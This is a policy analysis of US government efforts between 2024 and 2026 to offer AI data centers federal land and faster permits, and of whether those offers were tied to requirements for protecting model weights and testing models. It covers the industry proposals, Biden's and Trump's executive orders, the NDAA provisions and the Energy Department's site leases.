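Microsoft and Google also wrote to the White House in March 2025. According to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025), Microsoft asked for faster permits for data centers and energy projects, a stronger grid and better supply chains. Google asked for public investment in AI, partnerships with the national laboratories and preemption of state AI laws, which OpenAI also requested.

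The Data Center Coalition represents companies that own and operate data centers, along with large tenants. When the Department of Energy requested ideas about building on its land, the coalition responded with *DCC Comments on the Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). The coalition asked exactly how the department would speed up permits, power and orders for scarce equipment. It also asked for 99-year leases or, if the law didn't allow them, easy renewals without competition.

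Such long leases would make a security condition harder to maintain. Attackers' methods will change many times over a century, so the lease would need a way to update the requirements. Renewal without competition would also remove a natural opportunity for the agency to demand better protection.

The coalition was more cautious than OpenAI about flexible power. It supported exploring voluntary programs that reward data centers for cutting their power use, but noted that operators of many facilities have promised customers 99.999 percent uptime, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. A cluster that trains models can pause more easily than one that hosts a hospital's records.

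| Proposal | Main requests | What the company offered or supported | Was it the price of the help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2024 | AI Economic Zones, transmission, energy purchase commitments | Computing capacity for public universities | Yes, for state support |
| OpenAI, January 2025 | Zones and federal financial backing for energy projects | Voluntary testing; computing capacity for universities | Testing was the price of preemption; computing capacity was separate |
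| Anthropic, March 2025 | 50 GW by 2027, faster permits, federal property | Security standards; required testing if evidence justified it | No; security was tied to government purchases |
| Lehane for OpenAI, March 2025 | NEPA exclusions or waiver, tax incentives, priority for equipment | Voluntary testing | Only for preemption and liability protection |
| Data Center Coalition, May 2025 | Faster permits, 99-year leases | Exploring voluntary cuts in power use | No; it wanted rewards for taking part |
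| OpenAI, June 2025 | Zones, NEPA waivers, tax incentives | Computing grants; possible profit-sharing with residents | Grants were the price of public research funding |
| Anthropic, July 2025 | At least 50 GW by 2028, federal leases, faster grid connections | Data-center developers pay for new transmission | No security or testing obligation |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | Faster grid connections, priority for equipment | Lower power use at peak times | Yes, for faster connections |
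| Lehane for OpenAI, October 2025 | 100 GW a year nationwide, faster NEPA reviews | Voluntary testing through CAISI | Only for preemption and liability protection |

### Security as a condition abroad

Both companies supported something much closer to a security bargain for data centers in other countries. In March 2025 Lehane suggested security requirements for data centers in allied countries that buy American chips, including controls on staff and protection for model weights. Anthropic wanted countries with a high risk of chip smuggling to sign an agreement with the US government that included security measures against smuggling before they could host more than 50,000 chips from American companies.

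Stricter requirements make sense abroad, where smugglers can divert chips from a warehouse to China and American agencies have less power to investigate. But a hacker can steal weights over a network from a site in Texas as well as from one overseas. OpenAI's case for securing weights in allied countries therefore applies, at least in part, to its American sites.

### Would a company accept the condition?

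One reason for companies to accept security conditions is that the government has information they can't buy. OpenAI asked for classified intelligence about threats such as Chinese economic espionage, and Anthropic asked for classified channels to the intelligence agencies and faster security clearances for industry staff. OpenAI complained that clearing a company's facilities for classified work can take a year or longer. An agency could probably make a security condition more attractive by offering quick clearances and regular threat briefings with it.

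A company might also welcome a condition that makes its rivals spend as much on security as it does. This is an inference, though Anthropic's support for required testing suggests that it would accept some industry-wide rules. Such a condition would work better if it were attached to help that all competitors need rather than to federal land, because a rival could build on private land and avoid the cost.

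The companies' complaints about existing security rules suggest which conditions they would resist. In March 2025 OpenAI said that FedRAMP approval for cloud services took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for commercial standards, and that it saw no clear evidence that the extra time protected government data better. By October it had praised FedRAMP's faster new process, but it still objected to the overlap among FedRAMP, the Defense Department's cybersecurity certification and NIST's SP 800-171. All three are on the Institute for Progress's list of seven standards, so a condition based on that list would include rules that OpenAI wanted the government to simplify.

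These objections are to slow paperwork, not to security. OpenAI suggested several criteria for faster approval, including that a company had recently been tested by outside hackers and had dealt with every problem they found. That test resembles the red team in the Institute for Progress plan, and a company might accept it more readily than another long audit. OpenAI also proposed a "Classified Stargate", in which private investors and the government would build classified data centers for government AI, so it was evidently willing to work under strict security for a government customer. Similar rules at a commercial training site could be much less welcome, because limits on who can access the weights would probably slow down the company's own researchers.

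Companies would probably also resist giving officials access to their secrets. OpenAI wanted the technical data that companies voluntarily share with CAISI to be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. It also wanted testing to remain voluntary and argued that federal regulation should not come before standards that experts broadly agree on. A lease could include strict confidentiality terms, but that last objection would still apply to a security condition written before such a standard exists.

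A company has little reason to volunteer for a condition if it expects to get government help without it. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic applauded the administration's commitment to faster permits, which came with no requirement that commercial data centers secure model weights.

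## What did the January 2025 executive order demand?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office. It offered companies federal land and fast permits for frontier AI data centers. In return, the leases would require them to protect model weights, cooperate with government testers and meet many other conditions. Biden wanted the order partly because Middle Eastern subsidies were attracting American technology companies, according to Politico reporting cited in Scientific American's *Biden Opens Publicly Owned Land to Data Centers Run on Clean Energy*. The Institute for Progress published its Special Compute Zones plan soon after the order, partly to correct what it saw as the order's mistakes.

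### From a list of sites to full operation

The text in the Federal Register gives the Departments of Defense and Energy a tight timetable:

1. By February 28, 2025, each department would, if possible, identify at least three sites on its own land.
2. By March 31, the departments would open a competition for the sites, which would close within 30 days.
3. By June 30, they would announce the winners and publish a framework for the leases.
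4. By the end of 2025, federal agencies would aim to issue every permit needed for construction.
5. Construction would start by January 1, 2026, and the data centers would reach full capacity by December 31, 2027.

The departments were to prefer sites near high-voltage power lines with spare capacity, away from federally protected waters, and close to communities that wanted a data center. Before offering a site, each secretary also had to decide whether the department had the legal power to lease it. *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites* (2025), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, counts six data centers in the plan and calls the schedule ambitious because such projects often take years to permit.

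Applicants would have had 30 days to produce a construction schedule, a financing plan, a plan for eventually dismantling the site, a description of the frontier training they intended to do there, and proposed security measures. Gibson Dunn advised interested companies to start gathering this information before the competition opened.

Winners would still have had to apply for permits, with the agencies' help. The agencies would have had about six months to finish permitting, compared with the 2.2-year median for an environmental impact statement. To save time, the Defense Department would first have completed a programmatic review, the reusable kind of study that Anthropic later recommended, and reviews of individual sites would have built on it. Agencies would have assigned staff to the projects and tried to finish consultations on endangered species within 90 days.

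The Department of Energy would look for underused grid connections and put the winners in touch with owners of clean power projects that already had grid approval. It could also buy transformers and resell them. But Gibson Dunn pointed out that the order did nothing to speed up the state and local permits that new power lines would probably need. The order also left out the local distribution grids that states regulate. Raj Joshi of Moody's Ratings said in a statement carried by Bisnow, a real estate publication, that federal land would ease permitting but the supply of power would remain a key constraint.

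### The ten lease terms

Section 4(h) of the order lists what the leases or related contracts had to accomplish. The terms don't all apply to the same companies.

| Term | What the lease had to do | Companies named |
|---|---|---|
| (i) | Set target dates for starting construction and reaching full operation | The applicant |
| (ii) | Require enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour | Those building, owning or operating the infrastructure |
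| (iii) | Make companies pay all costs, including environmental reviews, new transmission, dismantling and market rent | All companies under contract |
| (iv) | Require adherence to cyber, supply-chain and physical security standards that cover model weights | None; the term covers property at the site |
| (v) | Require a memorandum with the AI Safety Institute on research and evaluations | Owners or operators of frontier data centers |
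| (vi) | Require reports on investors, and limits on those the government objects to | All companies under contract |
| (vii) | Require help with national-security assessments, and government access to models | Owners or operators |
| (viii) | Require a plan to offer spare computing capacity to startups and small firms | Owners or operators |
| (ix) | Require companies to explore clean energy sources such as geothermal | Owners or operators |
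| (x) | Require an "appropriate share" of advanced chips made in the United States, or a plan to qualify such chips for use | AI companies that own and operate their data centers |

"Companies under contract" here means what the order calls "non-Federal parties", private entities that have signed a contract with the Defense or Energy Department. An AI company that only rented computing capacity from the leaseholder would not necessarily have such a contract. Such a rental could easily have happened, because the framework let one firm own a facility and another operate it, and let both bring in others. The only term that names AI companies concerns buying American chips.

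### How the order would have protected model weights

Term (iv) applies to any model weights developed, acquired, modified, used or stored at the site. Because it attaches to the property, it would cover a tenant's weights as well as the leaseholder's, provided the leaseholder passed the obligation on to the tenant.

The term covers cyber, supply-chain and physical security but not personnel security, such as background checks. However, applicants had to propose rules for staff access in their security plans, so an agency could have written the winning applicant's proposed rules into the lease.

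The order left NIST and its AI Safety Institute to identify suitable security standards after consulting the Defense and Energy Departments and the Director of National Intelligence. The institute was also to write new security guidelines for training and running frontier models. Neither task had a deadline, so a company could have submitted its security plan in April 2025 and won a site in June without knowing what standard it would have to meet.

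A separate, firmer clause on computing hardware gave the Secretary of Defense a year to issue regulations for data centers on military land, with penalties for violations and a review at least once a year. The regulations had to include FedRAMP's high-impact standards, which are also on the Institute for Progress's list of seven. The Energy Department would impose substantively the same rules on its own sites, as far as the law allowed.

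The deadline for those regulations was January 14, 2026, two weeks after the target date for starting construction. A company that kept to the schedule would have settled much of its design before seeing the final rules. That matters most for physical security, because changing a building's layout costs far more once the concrete is poured.

### Testers, investors and government customers

Under term (v), the owner or operator of a frontier data center would sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute. The memorandum would "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" to assess the national-security and other significant risks of models at the site. The order did not specify how much access the testers would get or require companies to grant it before releasing a model. It also did not allow the institute to block a release, even after an alarming result.

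The term also posed a problem if the owner was a landlord, because the landlord would be promising cooperation on models that belonged to its tenant. An agency could have fixed this by having the tenant sign too, but the order didn't require that.

For a company like Anthropic, which already had a voluntary agreement with the institute, the memorandum might have changed little about the testing itself. But it would have been harder to abandon than the voluntary agreement, because the lease required it, and refusing to sign or honor it could have put the site at risk.

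Term (vii) was partly about using the models. Owners and operators would join in regular assessments of the models' implications for national security. According to the White House's statement and fact sheet on the order, *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Advance U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, these evaluations would look for both risks and ways to advance national-security objectives. Because the companies would commit to selling access at market terms or better, the government would be sure of being able to buy it, but not of getting a discount.

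The investor rules in term (vi) gave officials more direct control. Companies would report who had invested in the data center or in the models running there. The Secretaries of Defense and Energy could require limits on the involvement of anyone they considered a security concern, including people who only used the models. Foreign investment was a current issue, since a week earlier President-elect Trump had announced that Hussain Sajwani, a property developer in Dubai, would invest $20 billion in American data centers. The secretaries could have kept such an investor out of a federal site, but they had no comparable power over a dangerous model.

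All ten terms applied only as far as the secretaries' legal authority and the public interest allowed. The order cited no leasing law that lets a landlord demand access to AI models, so a company might have disputed that term. A secretary who thought a security requirement would slow construction too much could have argued that the public interest favored leaving it out. Outsiders could not have sued to restore it, because the order created no rights that anyone could enforce against the government.

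### Were there too many conditions?

The order mentioned "clean power" a dozen times, according to Roll Call's *Biden opens federal land for AI development* (2025). The Institute for Progress thought its clean-power rule would put companies building in the United States at a disadvantage. Trump's White House later complained that the order had "saddled" data centers on federal land with "pages of DEI and climate requirements", as quoted in National Law Review's *From Data Centers to Ideology* (2025).

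The order did include climate requirements. None of its ten lease terms mentions diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and the word "diversity" appears only in connection with the geology of geothermal sites. The closest provision is a selection criterion on labor standards, which covers matters such as prevailing wages, apprentices and union agreements.

The order made labor standards a preference rather than one of the ten terms. Applicants had to submit a labor plan, and the departments had to consider it when choosing winners. A department could then have turned a winner's plan into a contractual promise. The White House fact sheet, however, lists the standards as an obligation in the leases, and Axios (2025) also reported them as a requirement for building on federal land.

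Several of the lease terms required little. A company could satisfy (viii) by writing a plan for its spare computing capacity, and it could leave out any capacity dedicated to frontier training. Term (ix) required it only to explore some energy sources. Term (x) required it to buy American chips "to the maximum extent practicable", and officials would settle the amount project by project, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2025). Each term would still have taken time to negotiate, and the schedule left very little time to spare.

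The clean-power rule was much more burdensome. The new supply had to match the data center's consumption in every hour, so a company couldn't run on gas at night and make up for it with extra solar power at noon. The supply also had to be ready when the data center opened. Nuclear and geothermal plants would count, as would a gas plant that captured and permanently stored at least 90 percent of its carbon dioxide. But the Institute for Progress considered carbon capture and new nuclear designs difficult to scale up quickly, and no advanced geothermal project had yet produced power at utility scale.

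Companies might still have missed the 2027 deadline without the rule. The Institute for Progress itself estimated that an efficient gas plant takes at least three years to build, so a company that won a site in June 2025 and ordered a plant immediately would have had power in mid-2028 at the earliest, even if it could find a turbine. The complaint is stronger for the years after that, when companies with gas plants could keep expanding while those on federal sites waited for clean power.

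The official reason for making companies bring their own power was to keep other customers' bills from rising. Will LaRivee, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, also argued that households would otherwise compete with data centers for a limited supply of electricity. This is a good argument for requiring new power, but a new gas plant would also add to the supply. The requirement that the power be clean had a separate aim, to keep AI from increasing the grid's emissions.

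The clean-power requirement made the deal less attractive to companies, but Biden might not have been able to offer the deal without it. Before he signed the order, environmental groups had warned the administration against loosening environmental rules for data centers, and faster permits without any clean-power requirement would probably have lost their support.

The order also told the departments to choose at least one proposal from a group of small or medium-sized organizations, if a qualified group applied. LaRivee defended the terms for small firms by arguing that only the richest companies can afford a frontier data center and that federal help could strengthen their lead. But renting spare capacity to startups would make the security terms harder to meet, because it would bring outside users onto a site that held frontier model weights. The operator would have to keep the rented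 machines well apart from those holding the weights.

A company that disliked the order's terms could have built on private land, where none of them applied. Someone who cared mainly about theft would therefore have done better to drop the chip purchases and the clean-power rule and use the resulting goodwill to ask for stronger security. The order's qualification would have let the new administration do roughly this, because Trump's secretaries could have kept the security terms and found that the public interest did not support the clean-power one.

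### Were the security terms too weak?

The Institute for Progress also criticized the order's security requirements as too weak, describing them as an initial set that would not adequately protect strategically important AI technology from foreign adversaries. The order's text partly supports this view, since it set no minimum level of protection against state hackers and did not require anyone to test whether the defenses worked. It also offered companies none of the help the institute thought they needed, such as a government red team or warnings from the intelligence agencies.

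A defender of the order could reply that nobody had an adequate standard to put in it, as the Institute for Progress (2025) itself acknowledged. In a submission to the White House that March, the institute proposed a pilot project for a highly secure data center. It also noted that NVIDIA's latest chips could protect data across a rack of servers, but that the technology was not yet robust enough for a whole cluster.

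Leaving the standards open was therefore reasonable, provided the leases allowed the government to fill them in and update them later. Term (iv) was a step toward this, since it required the AI Safety Institute to support "ongoing improvement" of the security framework. But the order set no deadline for a first version of the standards. If NIST had been required to publish one before the competition opened, applicants could have estimated the cost of meeting it, and the departments could have compared security plans against it.

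The evaluation term is harder to defend, because the order left to later negotiation nearly everything that would have made the testing useful. Officials didn't need a new technical standard to require that testers see a model a certain number of days before its release, or that the company respond in writing to their findings. However, a softer memorandum may have been easier for companies to accept, and the AI Safety Institute was still new.

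### What the agencies did before the order ended

Trump revoked nearly eighty of Biden's executive orders soon after taking office, but not this one. LaRivee urged him to keep it and thought its support for geothermal power might help its chances, since Chris Wright, Trump's nominee for energy secretary, had called geothermal a promising resource.

The Energy Department carried out the search for sites about a month late. On April 3, 2025, its *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025) named 16 candidates, far more than the three Biden had asked for. insideHPC's *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites for Data Center and AI Infrastructure* (2025) shows that the department credited two of Trump's own orders in the announcement. Yet its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* kept almost exactly Biden's timetable for construction and operation.

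That request, which gave companies until May 7 to reply, was preparation for future competitions, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Trump Administration Makes Move To Build AI Infrastructure on Federal Lands*. The order had called for the competition itself by March 31. By June 30, when the departments should have announced the winners, the Energy Department had not yet settled on its sites.

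Trump revoked the January order on July 23, 2025, in an order that also set up the new faster-permitting program. The Energy Department chose four of its sites the next day, and Arnold & Porter's *Data Centers and Permitting Reform* (2025) noted that it was unclear what, if anything, would replace Biden's process for leasing them.

The Defense Department seems to have moved even more slowly. In October 2025 the Air Force offered more than 3,000 acres on five bases, which Breaking Defense called the department's first concrete step under Trump's July order. The Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* likewise cites only Trump's orders as the reason for the offer.

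Biden's order was revoked before any winners were chosen, so no company had a lease containing its ten terms, and the security conditions never bound anyone. At that point, the hardware regulations were not due for almost six more months.

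## What did the 2025 AI Action Plan keep, and what did it drop?

Trump revoked Biden's order on the day the White House released *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan and the new Executive Order 14318 kept Biden's offer of federal land and quick environmental reviews, and extended much of this faster process to data centers on private land. They also kept the idea of a federal security standard for AI data centers, but only for those that serve the military and the intelligence agencies. They dropped the requirements that companies on federal land protect model weights and cooperate with government testers.

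### Two meanings of "security"

In the plan's chapter on faster permits "while Guaranteeing Security," the security measures concern foreign equipment. According to the copy in AGORA's database, the new infrastructure must not contain adversaries' technology that could undermine American dominance in AI. The chapter recommends building the country's AI computing systems on American products and keeping foreign adversaries' software and hardware out of the energy and telecommunications networks that AI depends on. It doesn't specify whether officials would do this through general import rules or terms in each permit.

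Supply-chain protection is part of weight security, since a foreign agency could get in through a network switch with a hidden backdoor. But even if a data center were built entirely from American parts, an attacker could steal its weights by bribing an engineer or using a stolen password.

The chapter on high-security data centers requires much stronger security. The military and intelligence agencies will probably use AI on some of the government's most sensitive data, so their data centers must withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors." That is close to RAND's SL5, whereas Biden's order set no minimum security level for its leases. The plan recommends that the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST lead work with industry on new technical standards for these data centers, and that agencies make more use of classified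 computing.

The plan justifies this protection on the grounds that the government's data is secret, a rationale that doesn't cover most frontier training. A commercial training cluster may hold no government secrets, but a foreign state could still want the model weights.

To prevent theft from AI companies, the plan recommends only that agencies work with the leading ones to guard against hackers and disloyal staff. It also supports better methods for evaluating AI models, but doesn't ask companies to let in government testers in exchange for a permit or a site.

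In other areas, the administration was willing to attach conditions to federal help. The plan would limit AI funding for states whose AI laws might make the money less effective, and would have the government buy language models only from companies that keep them free of "top-down ideological bias." Federal agencies would also help American companies sell complete AI systems abroad if the deals met US-approved security requirements. OpenAI and Anthropic had also proposed stricter terms abroad than at home. But for chip factories in the United States, the plan recommends removing "extraneous policy requirements" from the subsidies.

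Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump’s sprawling artificial intelligence ‘Action Plan’* notes that the plan only recommends actions. Still, officials expected to carry out its policies within six to twelve months, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. An executive order on faster permits came out the same day as the plan, but the security standard remained a recommendation.

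### What Executive Order 14318 gives, and to whom

The order, as printed in the Federal Register, defines a data center project as a facility that needs more than 100 MW of new power for AI. That threshold is about a twelfth of the New Carlisle campus's peak demand. Almost every project that meets the definition also qualifies for help based on size alone.

The other criteria, such as $500 million in committed investment, matter mainly for projects that supply data centers, including power lines, pipelines, chip factories and power plants. The order names gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment and other sources that can run on demand, but not solar or wind.

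The threshold also covers many data centers that will never train a frontier model. Biden's order applied only to frontier sites, where strict protection for model weights makes sense. The same rules would be excessive for a 120 MW facility that runs customer service chatbots, so an official who wanted to add a security condition to the new program would first have to decide which sites needed it.

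Qualifying projects can get several kinds of faster approval:

- **Environmental review.** Agencies had ten days to list categorical exclusions that could help these projects, and the Council on Environmental Quality was to coordinate new ones.
- **A public timetable.** Under a 2015 law known as FAST-41, a federal council can publish a schedule for a project's permits and coordinate the agencies involved.
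- **Pollution rules.** The Environmental Protection Agency was to change regulations under the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and other laws to speed up permits, on private land as well as federal land.
- **Water permits.** The Army had 180 days to decide whether data centers needed their own nationwide permit for construction that affects water.
- **Endangered species.** Agencies would consult once about common construction work over the next ten years, so that they need not start from scratch at each site.
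- **Contaminated land.** The Environmental Protection Agency was to find polluted or abandoned industrial sites that data centers could reuse.

The order directs the Commerce Department to start a financial support program but doesn't specify an amount. It also makes federal money less likely to delay a project. If a loan or grant covers less than half of a project's cost, agencies are to presume that it doesn't give the government enough control over the project to trigger a NEPA review. The Institute for Progress had proposed paying out loans in stages to avoid the same delay.

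This presumption could make a security condition harder to add. It depends on the agency having little control over how a company uses the money, and a loan agreement that let officials inspect the site and order changes to its defenses might look like control. A company could then argue that it had lost the promised speed because of the security terms.

Before offering land, the Departments of the Interior and Energy are to consult industry and ask the Commerce Department which companies should get the sites. The Defense Department is to hold competitions for land on its bases under the law it generally uses to lease military property. These leases should support the department's energy, workforce and mission needs.

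### Does the order require any security?

The order does not mention model weights, model evaluations or reports on investors. FAST-41's public schedules would show agencies' progress on a permit but would give no information about the AI models in the data center.

The order's closest thing to a security condition is in the section on military leases, which are "subject to security and force protection considerations." *Force protection* means keeping troops and bases safe. The Defense Department could use the phrase to justify fences, guards and background checks on construction crews, and perhaps also protection for a tenant's model weights, but the order leaves that last decision to the department.

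The permits therefore do not depend on weight security or evaluation access. The order sets no such condition for land or loans either, though the agencies that grant them can add one.

### Preparing a bargain, or giving the speed away

A defender of the plan could say that it was right to start with the security standard that Biden's leases had lacked. The agencies with the most experience of foreign hackers would help write the standard for the hardest case and test it on the government's own buildings. Officials could later put a version of it into commercial leases. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump AI Action Plan Key Insights* predicts that the plan's policies, if implemented, will impose substantial new obligations on AI companies, particularly those with federal contracts.

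There would still be time to do this. At the rate the largest AI data centers are growing, most of the sites a standard would need to protect don't exist yet, and their builders will also want land and loans.

The 2025 AI Action Plan never proposes applying its security standard to commercial sites. Much of the speed it offers also comes from general rules, such as categorical exclusions, that are available to any eligible company. Officials would have to rewrite those rules before they could require security measures in return, and companies that had already built would have no reason to agree.

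The order therefore granted the general permitting help without requiring anything in return, whether or not that was the intent. Officials decide on land and loans case by case, so a bargain was still possible for these, but only if someone finished the standard before the agencies signed the most important leases.

### The government's own data centers

The main follow-up on high-security data centers came almost a year later. On June 5, 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI in the military and intelligence agencies. It gave officials 90 days, until early September, to write a roadmap for getting these agencies enough computing power. The roadmap should include commissioning high-security AI computing facilities and a range for testing AI in national security work, if Congress provides the money. The White House's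 *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the directive as driving the "buildout" of such facilities, but the directive requires only a plan for them.

The same memorandum gave the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI. The agencies may share threat intelligence, run joint red-team exercises, help vet staff, support security research and strengthen companies' data centers. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* notes that the effort is voluntary.

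Much of this matches the help that the Institute for Progress wanted to give companies as part of its bargain. OpenAI and Anthropic had also asked for some of it, especially classified warnings about foreign spies. The government is now offering it without requiring a minimum level of security in return. That weakens the government's bargaining position, but it may still be sensible because companies with poor defenses need the help most, although they can also decline it.

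The memorandum is firmer about the risks that suppliers pose to the government. Agencies must make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can switch off or secretly change an AI system the military depends on. They must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with limited exceptions. These conditions do little to protect the suppliers' model weights from theft.

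The government depends heavily on the companies that supply its AI. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, writes that the security agencies run on AI infrastructure they do not own. A standard that covered only government facilities could keep the agencies' data safe while the companies that built their models trained the next ones under weaker protection.

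Private companies are also building secure capacity for these customers. CoreWeave, a cloud company, and Leidos, a defense contractor, plan to run an AI cloud inside data centers accredited for highly classified work (Constantin 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). Amazon's cloud division launched a service for contractors' classified work and offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits (Konkel 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*). These companies accept strict security because the customer requires and pays for it. Neither deal shows that they would accept it for commercial AI training in exchange for a faster permit.

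GAO, Congress's audit office, explains in *Federal Data Centers* that a 2023 law directed the White House budget office to set minimum requirements for ordinary federal data centers. In June 2026 the law was about to expire without a replacement, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *US communities face uncertainties as federal data center law expires*.

### Security through defense contracts

Congress has gone further than the plan in one respect. The National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy law, orders security requirements for companies that supply AI to the military. The fiscal year 2026 version became law in December 2025, and Congress is still working on the 2027 version.

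| Provision | What it does | Who has to act | Is it a condition of land or faster permits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 law, section 1512 | Creates a security policy for AI used in the Defense Department | The department | No |
| 2026 law, section 1513 | Creates cyber and physical security requirements that cover model weights | Companies that develop, run, store or host AI for the department | No; it is a condition of contracts |
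| 2026 law, section 1531 | Makes the department consider energy and usage when data centers go onto bases | The department | No |
| 2026 law, section 1533 | Creates a framework for assessing AI models, including tests and security requirements | The department | No |
| 2026 law, section 6601 | Produces guidance on preventing theft by foreign states | The NSA | No |
| 2027 House bill, components ban | Bars certain foreign-made parts from data centers on leased military land | Companies leasing the land | Yes, but it doesn't cover weight security as a whole |

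Section 1513 matters most for weight security. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Defense Department to write a framework for protecting against theft, tampering, insider threats and compromised supply chains. Requirements should be stricter for systems that could do more harm if stolen. The strictest should provide protection similar to that of *national security systems*, the government's term for computers that handle matters such as intelligence and military command.

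The department must then write these requirements into its purchasing rules. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) calls the mandate "an important first" and says it would become part of the department's existing cybersecurity certification. A company that refused would lose defense contracts but keep any permits it had.

This is close to what Anthropic suggested in March 2025, but the section applies to more than government servers. It covers the weights, source code and training data of any system the department acquires, and applies to the system's development as well as its use. Under that wording, the requirements could apply to a commercial cluster where a company trained a model it later sold to the Pentagon. They would not cover a model the department hadn't bought.

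The law also directs the department to weigh the benefits of security against how much it would slow AI development. A bargain would compensate the company for that slowdown with faster power. Section 1513 offers no compensation, so if a safeguard slows a company down too much, the department's main option is to require less security.

The section requires a progress update to Congress in mid-June 2026 but sets no deadline for the framework itself. It is still the best evidence that a bargain could follow, because a host agency could copy the finished requirements into a lease. Section 1533 could similarly help with testing. Its framework for assessing models is due by June 2027, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), though it is meant for models the department develops or buys.

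Section 6601 of the FY2026 NDAA deals directly with theft by foreign states but requires nothing of companies. The NSA must identify weaknesses in advanced AI and ways to defend it, and may work with companies that volunteer (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")*, 2025). A June 2025 bill would also have had the NSA consider when the government might need to build highly secure AI systems itself (congress.wiki, 2025). A year later, a member revived the idea in an amendment sent to the House Rules Committee (2026), which called for a study of a secure project to build highly advanced AI, along with strategies to protect model weights from other states.

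### A real lease condition, and the Army's objection

The House passed its 2027 defense bill in July 2026 with a security condition for data centers on military land. Representative Cory Mills's provision would bar companies that lease the land from using certain circuit boards, advanced chips and other components that the Pentagon considers risky because of where they were made. This would turn the Action Plan's warning about adversaries' technology into a binding rule. The provision covers only the supply chain, so a company could comply and still have weak passwords and no background checks.

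The Army objected anyway, warning that the ban could endanger more than $1.3 billion in planned private investment, according to Newsmax's *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans* (2026). *The Army wants to build a better data center* (Myers, 2026) reported that by then the Army had asked industry for ideas, received 200 proposals, and was moving ahead with data centers. An agency that wants private investment on its land has a reason to resist any condition that might drive companies away, including one on model weights. Congress may therefore have to write such a condition into law if it wants every agency to apply it.

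So far, lawmakers have paid more attention to other effects of these sites. *Pentagon's Military Base Data Center Plans Draw Congressional Scrutiny* (Prior, 2026) describes their concerns about energy and water. The House's defense spending bill would require scrutiny of data centers proposed for bases, according to *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026). The components ban was not yet law in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House-passed bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version.

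## What do governments now ask for in exchange for land and speed?

US agencies that offer land for AI data centers mainly want new power plants, rent and protection for other customers' electricity bills. Their invitations to bid also contain security terms, but most of these are for screening a company's owners or protecting the federal site next door. The Army will reject a data center bid that doesn't include a power plant, but no agency has announced a similar rule requiring a plan to protect model weights.

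### The Energy Department's sites

In July 2025 the Energy Department narrowed its 16 candidate sites to four: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Paducah plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said building there would make the grid more reliable, strengthen national security and lower energy costs. In *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*, the department wrote that it thought it could choose partners by the end of the year.

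The department then invited bids separately for each site. Idaho came first, in September 2025, with about 44,000 acres on offer. Oak Ridge and Savannah River followed at the end of that month, and Paducah in early November. Perkins Coie compared the four solicitations and found that all sought the same kinds of project. A company could propose to build a data center and power plant together, build them in phases, or build only the energy infrastructure. At Savannah River, officials told bidders they would not consider a proposal without power generation.

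Companies take the land as it is and pay for nearly everything. Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm advising applicants, explained that the department would put no money into the Idaho projects and wanted its rent mostly in cash, although applicants could offer something in kind. Applicants could also apply for a federal energy loan, but doing so would not affect the lease.

Keeping loans and leases separate makes it harder to bargain for security, because the officials negotiating an Idaho lease couldn't promise a loan in return for stronger protection.

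The department expected to announce its Idaho selections on December 19, 2025, but its largest announcements since then have come from other sites. It received proposals for Oak Ridge but is turning them down for now. Ben Williams, a spokesman for the department's Oak Ridge cleanup office, said the department would concentrate on finishing the leases at Paducah and Portsmouth, Ohio, according to Hellbender Press' *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* (2026). He did not rule out a data center at Oak Ridge later.

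On July 20, 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, chose the engineering contractor Amentum as the preferred bidder for Savannah River, to negotiate a lease in phases. The plan is for a 1 GW data center with about 2 GW of on-site generation, starting with natural gas and moving to nuclear power. NNSA (2026) stressed that the choice was not a final award and that any agreement would still depend on permits and "safety and security evaluations."

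Nine days later the department announced a 1.8 GW campus at Paducah, where the government once enriched uranium. Brookfield, an investment company, would build and run the data center, and NextEra Energy would supply its power. The companies put the cost at $100 billion, all privately funded. According to the Paducah American Energy Hub's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the site should host computing for "America's most advanced artificial intelligence companies." If it does, it will probably hold model weights that a foreign state would want to steal.

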